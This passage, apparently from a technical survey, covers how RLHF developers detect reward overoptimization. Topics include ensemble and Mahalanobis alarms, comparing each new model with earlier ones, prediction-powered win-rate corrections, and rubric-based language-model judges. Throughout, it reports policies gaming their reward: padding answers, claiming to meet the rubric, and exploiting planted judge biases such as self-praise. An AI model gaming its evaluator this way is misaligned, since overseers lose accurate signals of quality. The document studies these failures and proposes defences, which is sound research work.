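The variance can also rise when training is going well, because a policy that learns to write better answers may write ones unlike those the reward models were trained on. The variance also doesn't show which model is wrong. It may be most useful for deciding which answers people should read. A team could send raters the answers with the highest variance along with a random sample of the others, because answers like C won't be among those with the highest variance.

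### Alarms that need only one reward model

InfoRM provides an alarm without an ensemble. It compresses each prompt and answer into a short list of numbers and calculates the score from that list alone. During training, a penalty discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help to predict people's choices. Miao and colleagues then look for answers whose lists are unusual:

1. Compress a set of answers from the starting policy, and calculate the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together.
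2. Compress each answer from the trained policy into a list s, and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the average, D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].
3. Flag the answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting policy's answers, assuming that their lists follow a bell curve in every direction.
4. Report the share of flagged answers, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

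The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose the list contains two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the average by 0.5 on only the first number has a distance of 0.5, but one that differs by 0.5 on only the second has a distance of 5, well above the 1% threshold of about 3.

Miao and colleagues tested this with four base models on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward hacking if it was overcautious, off-target, long-winded or repetitive. Answers with this label consistently had much larger distances than the rest. When they trained a policy on an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the policy's win rates, as judged by GPT-4, declined late in training.

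This is encouraging, but GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the win rates, so the study doesn't show whether the alarm matches human judgement. The 1% threshold also relies on the bell-curve assumption, and the team removed outliers from the starting set to improve the fit. A developer could check the false-alarm rate by calculating the MOP on fresh answers from the starting policy.

The method also depends on InfoRM's compressed representation. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal features didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking, so a team can't just add this alarm to its existing reward model. If the policy trains on another reward model, the team has to run InfoRM alongside it. Using InfoRM to supply the reward removes the need for a second model, but the alarm then depends on the same representation that the policy may be exploiting.

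As with an ensemble's disagreement, D can be used in the reward or kept as an alarm. Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of D from the reward. The MOP stayed low in those runs, but this is weak evidence of success, because they had trained the policy to keep D small. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence. GPT-4 preferred the version with the penalty to InfoRM alone, especially on harmlessness, where InfoRM's win rate had still declined late in training.

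The distance is closely related to disagreement in an ensemble. Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in s, measured from their average, and that the preference data leaves some uncertainty about the weights. Under simplifying assumptions, the lowest score that any plausible set of weights would give is

ordinary score − constant × D

Subtracting the distance is therefore like taking the minimum over an infinite ensemble of heads on one backbone, and it has the same weakness. If the backbone represents a bad answer as if it were an ordinary one, the distance will be small and none of the heads will detect the problem.

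Disagreement between reward models and distance from the starting policy can reveal different problems. If all the reward models overrate an answer unlike anything the starting policy wrote, their disagreement will be low, but the distance may be large. Both measures would probably miss a familiar kind of answer that becomes too common, such as the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. All the reward models favored lists, and an individual list would not have looked unusual.

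## Comparing each new model with the previous one

Reward models trained on similar data can all miss the same problem, so a developer also needs fresh human judgements. A team that trains in repeated rounds already collects these to update its reward model, and with a little planning it can also use them to check whether people prefer the new policy to the old one.

### What each round adds

Iteration guards against drift in two ways, and Meta used both for Llama 2. First, new comparisons keep the reward model's training data up to date with the latest policy's answers. Second, when a pair contains one answer from the new policy and one from the old, the same label also records which policy's answer the annotator preferred.

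Touvron and colleagues also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as test data, which let them measure the reward models' accuracy on recent answers.

The drawback of using old answers is that each pair gives the reward model only one answer from the latest policy instead of two. But reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, and a reward model learns little from a choice between two similar answers. For this reason, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had annotators talk to several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. This also let the researchers compare the policies with each other.

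### The skill that V3 lost

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF, V1 to V5. Up to V3, it fine-tuned each version only on the best answers sampled from the previous version. The models kept improving overall, but Meta noticed from reading V3's answers that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines.

From then on, Touvron and colleagues also trained on the best answers from all earlier versions. They report that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

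The loss would barely have changed the overall win rate. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for a poem, and the new policy wins 25% of those comparisons instead of the 50% it would have won with its old skill. Its overall win rate drops by half a point, and the team would need about 38,000 comparisons to measure it to within half a point. But with 100 comparisons on poems alone, the team could measure the poem win rate to within about 8.5 points, which is enough to detect a drop from 50% to 25%. It therefore makes sense to keep a small set of prompts for each important skill, and to read some answers in case a skill is missing from the list.

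### Making the comparison fair

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but the comparison can still favor one policy. Meta varied the temperature when it sampled the answers. Imagine that two policies are equally good, and that people prefer an answer sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to one sampled at 1.2 in 60% of cases. If the new policy gets the lower temperature in 70% of pairs, its win rate will be

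0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

Assigning the temperatures at random, without regard to the policy, would bring the expected win rate back to 50%.

Using the same temperature for both policies isn't entirely neutral either, because training changes how temperature affects a policy's answers. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature for best-of-n shifted during RLHF, and that for the trained policy it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 answers. It is usually most useful to compare the answers users would get, with each policy at the settings planned for its release.

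Anthropic had a similar problem with top-p sampling, which limits each step to the most likely words. Its RLHF policies did better without top-p sampling, so the team stopped using it when comparing snapshots. The gaps between its starting models were then smaller than in an earlier study. Bai and colleagues think the sampling change was the main reason, but they also suggest that the pool of raters had changed, or that raters expected more after using better models.

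The overall win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. For example, a new policy might win 58% of comparisons on coding and 46% on writing. If 70% of annotators' prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, its overall win rate is 54.4%. If only 30% of users' requests are about coding, its win rate on the users' mix is 49.6%. A team can correct for this difference by calculating a win rate for each type of prompt and weighting it by how often users make that type of request.

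Annotators' prompts can also change over time. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that experienced crowdworkers drifted towards more esoteric conversations. V3's win rate over V2 and V2's win rate over V1 might therefore be measured on quite different prompts. Including the same few hundred prompts in every round makes the results easier to compare. The annotation tool should randomize which answer appears first and hide which policy wrote it.

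### How many comparisons a team needs

With n independent comparisons and no ties, the 95% interval for a win rate p is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

When the win rate is near 50%, its margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 2 points with about 2,400. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 9,600 comparisons, because halving it requires four times as many.

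A team needs more comparisons than this to detect a small improvement reliably. If people truly prefer the new policy 52% of the time, a test with 2,400 comparisons has only about an even chance of distinguishing it from a tie. For an 80% chance, the team needs about 4,900. In Meta's character chat project, described earlier, human judges preferred each new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time before launch. A test with 1,000 comparisons per version would not have distinguished any of those results from a tie.

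Ties narrow the interval when each counts as half a win. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, 1,000 comparisons give a margin of 2.6 points instead of 3.1.

The formula is too optimistic if the comparisons aren't independent. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, and a typical conversation contained about four comparisons. One annotator's choices tend to resemble each other, since someone who likes short answers will keep choosing them. If each annotator makes m comparisons and any two of them have correlation ρ, the effective number of comparisons is

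n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 20 annotators make 50 comparisons each, a correlation of 0.02 between judgments by the same annotator makes the 1,000 comparisons equivalent to about 505 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 4.4. Recruiting more annotators and giving each fewer comparisons would help more than asking the same 20 to do more.

### Correcting a reward model with a small human sample

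A reward model can judge 10,000 pairs quickly, but its errors may favor the new policy. Human judgments avoid that problem but are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine the two. People judge a small random sample of the pairs, and the team uses that sample to estimate and remove the reward model's bias.

Suppose the reward model favors the new policy on 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, chosen at random from the same source, it favors the new policy 61% of the time, but people do so only 54% of the time. The reward model is 7 points too generous on the pairs that people judged, so the team subtracts 7 points from its result on the rest:

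corrected win rate = 60% − (61% − 54%) = 53%

On its own, the reward model's 60% has a margin of error of only 1 point because it comes from many pairs. That margin is misleading because it accounts for chance but not bias.

The interval for the corrected figure depends on how often the reward model and people agree. Let f be 1 when the reward model favors the new policy and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for people. With n human-judged pairs and N others, the 95% interval is

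corrected win rate ± 1.96 × √[Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N]

Var(f − Y) is the share of pairs on which f and Y disagree, minus 0.07². If they agree on 80% of pairs, the variance is 0.20 − 0.0049, or about 0.195, and the result is 53% ± 4.0 points.

The 500 human choices alone give 54% ± 4.4 points, so the reward model narrows the interval only slightly. If it agrees with people on 65% of pairs, the corrected interval is ± 5.2 points, and the team would have done better to use the human choices alone. In this example, the correction narrows the interval only when agreement is above about 76%. For comparison, Meta's helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices on Meta's helpfulness data.

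A later version of the method avoids this problem by giving the reward model a weight, λ:

corrected win rate = 54% + λ × (60% − 61%)

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human result alone. The best value is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this approach to comparisons between translation systems. It shows that with the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from human judgements alone, however biased the automatic scores are. When the unlabelled sample is large, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic results. In practice the team has to estimate λ from its data, so the guarantee is only approximate. This table applies both versions to the example.

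| Reward model agrees with people on | Original correction | Weighted correction | Human labels saved by the weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of pairs | 53.0% ± 5.2 | 53.7% ± 4.2 | 8% |
| 80% of pairs | 53.0% ± 4.0 | 53.4% ± 3.5 | 34% |
| 90% of pairs | 53.0% ± 2.9 | 53.2% ± 2.7 | 62% |

The team can conclude that people prefer the new policy only with 90% agreement. With reward models as accurate as Llama 2's, the method would correct the bias but save few labels.

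The saving in human labels can be small in practice. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimates the win rate of an early GPT-4 Turbo model from 5,360 human comparisons, using a language model's preference labels as the predictions. The correlation between the model's labels and the human ones was 0.18, so using the model's labels would save only about 3% of the human labels.

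The choice of correction also matters. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests several corrections on real user votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the votes as the human sample. One approach estimates how often the automatic judge errs in each direction, then uses those error rates to calculate the win rate. In the example with 65% agreement, the reward model favors the new policy on 74% of the pairs where people do and on 46% of the pairs where they don't. Its overall figure of 60% therefore corresponds to a win rate of 50.5%, not 53%. This calculation is very unstable when the reward model is inaccurate. In this example, each one-point change in the reward model's figure changes the corrected win rate by 3.5 points.

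All these corrections require the human-judged pairs to be drawn at random from the same population as the rest. If annotators pick the pairs they find interesting, the bias measured on those pairs may not apply to the others. The same problem can arise when an annotation system uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for that case, but choosing pairs at random is simpler when there are only two versions to compare.

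The reward model also must not be trained on the human choices used to correct it, or it will look more accurate than it is. A team that uses comparisons between the old and new models for both training and correction should set some aside before retraining, as Meta did with its test sets.

The method doesn't need a held-out reward model, because the human sample shows the bias of whichever model the team uses. But each version needs a fresh sample, since the bias can change as the policy does. The correction also measures drift. If it grows from 2 points to 4 and then 7 over three versions, the reward model is overrating the policy by more each time. Random mistakes wouldn't explain this, because they pull a win rate towards 50%. The estimate is noisy, however. With 65% agreement and 500 pairs, a correction of 7 points has a margin of error of about 5 points.

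A team can estimate how many human comparisons it needs by multiplying the usual number by one minus the squared correlation. If the unlabelled sample is very large, a margin of 2 points would require about 2,200 human comparisons at 65% agreement, 1,540 at 80% and 850 at 90%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives fuller formulas and warns that researchers who treat predictions as true labels will collect too few human labels.

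### Anthropic's iterated training

Bai and colleagues ran an early test of whether fresh preference data improves a policy. They updated their preference models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from the new policies. Each time, they added the new data to the old and retrained both from scratch.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the new data. But the new policy was also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. It trained two policies only for helpfulness, with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used comparisons from the early models only, while the other used about 15,000 each from the early models, best-of-n sampling and the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

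This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of iteration, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs no retrained policy. Bai and colleagues also say that the crowdworkers' work probably improved during the project, so better labelling of the later comparisons may have contributed to the result.

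Better answers remained harder to judge than weaker ones even with fresh training data. As described earlier, accuracy fell from 74% on the early models' answers to 67% on the iterated policies', although the final preference model had trained on both kinds. By the formula used earlier for Llama 2, detecting the same change in win rate takes about twice as many prompts at 67% accuracy as at 74%. The automatic check therefore becomes less sensitive as the policy improves.

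Llama 2 reports that Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of annotators' choices when they rated one answer "significantly better", but only 60.9% when they rated it "slightly better". If two successive versions of a model write similar answers, most comparisons between them will be close, and the reward model will be least reliable on those comparisons.

### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues studied repeated rounds in more detail, using a gold reward model instead of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the primary reward models 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose one answer from each pair. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They measured gold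 scores on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated most setups with eight random seeds.

The researchers varied how much each round kept from earlier rounds, beginning with the preference data. They trained the reward model on only the latest comparisons, on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, or on all the comparisons from every round.

Every option did much better than a single round. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats, and the score ended up below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL, including when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 comparisons. Fresh data therefore helped even though the amount of data did not increase, as in Anthropic's experiment.

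Pooling all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the others. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers would have shown how much of the advantage came from the amount of data alone.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With the small reward models, averaging the scores or weights did no better overall than using the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better and came close to the results from pooled data.

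The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference, and returning to the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had new data. Starting from a blend of the latest policy's weights and its weights at the start of the previous round gave steady improvement, but it couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimized most.

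A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already gone wrong. The researchers suggest that long training had left the policy with too little variety in its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the policy still produces.

The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup. Average scores showed only part of this overoptimization. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of primary and gold scores, the difference grew again at high KL in every round, most rapidly in the first.

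### Did iteration prevent drift in Llama 2?

Meta suggested that repeated updates may have kept its own reward models and its more general one from diverging. The simulation makes this plausible. Meta kept adding to its preference data, and it started each new version from the base model, like the most reliable setup in the simulation. In the simulation, that combination narrowed the gap between the primary and gold scores from round to round.

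But the simulation favors iteration more than real training does, because the gold model both labels the comparisons and defines the true score, so every new label brings the reward model closer to the truth. Meta's new labels came from annotators, so they could only make its reward models better at predicting what annotators would choose. If annotators liked confident answers too much, 14 weekly batches of labels would have reinforced that preference in the reward models.

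Meta's policies also probably needed less correction. When fine-tuning on the best of 100 answers, the target policy is about 3.6 nats from the policy that generated the answers, while Wolf and colleagues trained to distances well past 200 nats. Distances aren't directly comparable across the two methods, though. Meta didn't report a run that kept the reward models unchanged, which would have tested its explanation directly.

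Iteration is therefore a credible explanation for Meta's result, but not the only one. The experiments support the narrower claim that fresh comparisons reduce overoptimization against the people or model that supplied them.

### How small steps can hide slow drift

A team that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If people prefer each new version to the last only 49% of the time, every version will look roughly as good as the one before in a test with 1,000 comparisons and a margin of 3 points. In about a quarter of such tests, the worse version will score above 50% by chance.

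Under the Bradley-Terry formula, differences in score add up. If each new model has a 49% win rate against the previous one, the score changes by log(0.49 / 0.51), or −0.04, each round. After ten rounds the total is −0.4, and people would prefer the latest model to the original 40% of the time.

Adding up the ten results is an inefficient way to estimate the latest version's win rate against the original, because the errors add up too. Even with 10,000 comparisons in total, the estimate could be anywhere from 31% to just under 50%. If people compared the latest version directly with the original, 1,000 comparisons would give 40% ± 3 points.

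Comparing the latest model directly with the original can also reveal a decline when every step looked like progress. Suppose answers grow 15% longer each round and people usually choose the slightly longer one. After ten rounds the answers are four times as long, and people may well prefer the original model's. Comparing each model only with the previous one would still show ten improvements in a row, and Bradley-Terry scores can't represent this cycle of preferences.

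Old versions are therefore worth keeping so that each annotation batch can include one from several rounds back. The original version is a good choice at first. But once the latest version beats it 95% of the time, a small decline hardly changes the win rate, so a more recent version gives a more sensitive comparison.

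## Language-model judges as held-out evaluators

Many developers now train on scores from a language-model judge that marks each answer against a written list of criteria. A policy can exploit this judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's, so developers still need an evaluator that isn't used in training. Recent studies have used a stronger judge or a panel of judges from several companies for this. However, a held-out judge that marks against the same list will miss whatever the list leaves out.

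### Marking answers against a rubric

In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with its own rubric. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the answer should avoid, and the judge decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as a share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs:

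reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature, with −2 for recommending aspirin. Not recommending aspirin counts as earning 2 points, so the maximum is 12. An answer that covers urgent care and warning signs and doesn't recommend aspirin scores 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 out of 12, or 83%. An answer that leaves out urgent care but gets everything else right still scores 7 out of 12, or 58%.

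Real rubrics are much longer. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used for *Rubric Dropout* average about 30 criteria. They come from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics generated automatically from reference answers.

Developers tend to choose a cheap training judge because it has to grade several answers to every prompt. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per word of input.

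Suppose each training step produces 512 answers, and every 20 steps a stronger judge scores 1,000 of the policy's answers as a check. The training judge scores 10,240 answers between checks. If the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per answer, the checks cost about twice as much as the training judge. That is expensive for a check, but training with the stronger judge would cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

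### A panel of three judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. In each subject, one training run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score came from the judges.

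To measure how much of the policy's apparent progress was false, the team defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this newly credited weight that all three panel judges reject. Here is an invented example for one prompt:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before | Training judge, now | Panel judges who credit it now |
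|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Gives the temperature that counts as a fever | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why aspirin is unsafe | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The newly credited weight is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 3 of those 9 points, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. If a majority of the panel were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 56%.

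Mahmoud and colleagues measured the rate on 300 test prompts in each subject:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

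In medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small policies. But GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer cheap judges agreed with the panel more often. GPT-5-nano, for example, reached 89% agreement in medicine and 85% in science.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any more than before. Judges make random mistakes, so they will change some criteria from "not met" to "met" even when the answer is no better. Suppose 60 genuine new credits and 40 mistaken ones appear between two early checkpoints, so the rate is 40%. If the policy then stops learning, the genuine credits might fall to 20 while the mistaken ones stay at 40, and the rate would rise to 67%.

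The scores suggest that random mistakes aren't the whole explanation, because they remove credits as well as add them and so wouldn't keep pushing up the training judge's average. In the weak-judge runs, that average peaked at or near the final checkpoint. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain according to the paper's scores, although the paper says a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%. The drop under the weak judge is small, but it supports the panel's result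 with different criteria and a different grader.

The unanimous rule is meant to make the exploitation rate a cautious estimate, and it does if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. But the three judges aren't fully independent. In the RewardBench tests described earlier, three frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by the formula used earlier for annotators. The panel is also connected to the training judges, because OpenAI made both of them and GPT-5.4, which is on the panel. If GPT-5.4 credits the same mistakes as the training judge, the unanimous rule will leave those mistakes out of the rate.

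### How the training judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of about 53,000 mistaken credits, then had GPT-5.4-nano sort the descriptions by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as two warning signs where the rubric asked for three. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the causes occurred in almost the same proportions.

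The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes than the weaker one, but they were of the same kinds, which is discouraging for a developer who hopes a stronger judge will make different mistakes. However, the comparison covers only two judges from one company, and another language model sorted the mistakes by kind.

Changing the judge's instructions might help. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that earned high marks by claiming that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The team searched for such claims and regraded the answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. The paper also reports a run in which all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric score can't be used to separate good answers from bad ones on those prompts, but a stricter judge may do so.

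### Taking the rubric away

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, a majority of the judges preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the starting model 82% of the time without it. On 304 of those prompts, the majority preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the starting model without it.

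The judges' ratings without the rubric suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. Its overall rating fell by a point, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share it met of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 52% to 50%.

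In the earlier model of shared errors, judges that use the same rubric all make the same errors on anything it leaves out, so those errors have a correlation of 1 between judges. Adding judges to the panel or choosing better ones won't reveal these errors, so a held-out judge needs different criteria or none.

Even without the rubric, the judges' instructions favored the starting model's shorter answers. They listed five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred.

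*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using the same judge with two sets of criteria. After rubric-based training on medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so the difference must come from the criteria. A team that used only the first set would have reported an improvement, even if it had used a held-out judge and new prompts.

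Scores from a second judge, from the same family as the training judge, also fell on the physicians' criteria, but by less. This matches the earlier finding that a held-out evaluator closely related to the training evaluator tends to understate drift.

The paper attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. In the fever example, an answer that omits the urgent-care advice can make up the lost points on other criteria. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another approach, repairing faults in the rubrics before training.

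*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows how unreliable a single judge without a rubric can be. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, so both favored the same model. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. At least one judge was badly wrong about the science answers, and only human evaluation could settle which one.

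### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy gives to those answers when it can see the rubric.
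3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when the policy sees only the user's prompt.
4. Subtract the average in step 2 from the average in step 3.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. Each token is then, on average, about 74% as likely without the rubric, since e^−0.3 is 0.74. A gap near zero means the policy writes nearly the same answers with or without the rubric, as it should if it has learned to meet the criteria unprompted.

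The measure correlated closely with the panel's score, at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. In the weak-judge runs, both peaked in mid-training, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop training. The measure's peak was within 100 steps of the panel's in every run.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise and then level off will be strongly correlated. The matching peaks are better evidence, although the team trained only one policy in each setting. The measure also depends on the policy still writing good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs, where the panel's scores for those answers stayed high throughout.

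The more serious limit is that the measure shows only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the measure kept improving until the end, yet the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric. A team could use the measure to decide when to stop training with a weak judge, but not to detect a bad rubric.

### What Rubric Dropout changed

Yang and colleagues' two judges scored an 8-billion-parameter policy every 20 training steps. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the scores grew from 29 points to 44, which a fixed bias in either judge can't explain. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

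By then the training judge's mistakes were almost all in the policy's favor, so they inflated the score instead of just adding noise. On the medical answers, in 41.5% of all cases the training judge credited a criterion that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened in only 2.5%.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt face the same shortened rubric, so they remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with half the criteria dropped:

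| Subject | Training | Highest score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | Rubric Dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | Rubric Dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Rubric Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without Rubric Dropout. Stopping full-rubric training at its peak would have helped more, since that policy then scored 10 points higher than the Rubric Dropout policy's late average. Picking the highest of 30 test scores slightly overstates the peak, but not by 10 points.

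The evidence for the remedy is also weak, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. Trained on the full rubric, it averaged 23.2 late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it averaged 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but the 2-point gain in medicine could be due to chance.

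### Planting a bias in the judge

In these experiments, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's flaws the policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a flaw of their own. Their reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the ordinary score runs from 0 to 1 and the bonus is 1 if an answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The ordinary score, which they call the clean score, acts as a held-out evaluator that is free of the planted bias.

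A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with each bias on two datasets, one of instructions and one of HealthBench conversations, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. In those six, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell, so a held-out judge without the bias would have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the reward was clearly above the clean score and the feature was common in the highest-scoring answers. This ranged from step 68 for warm closings on HealthBench to step 478 for self-praise on instructions. Exploitation tended to start sooner for features that good answers already contained more often. Such features may also be the hardest for a held-out judge to catch, because their presence in good answers could lead other judges to reward them too.

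An ordinary held-out judge, which may share the planted bias, did worse than the clean score. Wang and colleagues tested the policies trained on instructions with IFBench, whose instructions a program can check, and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers:

| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
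| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for a fixed layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |

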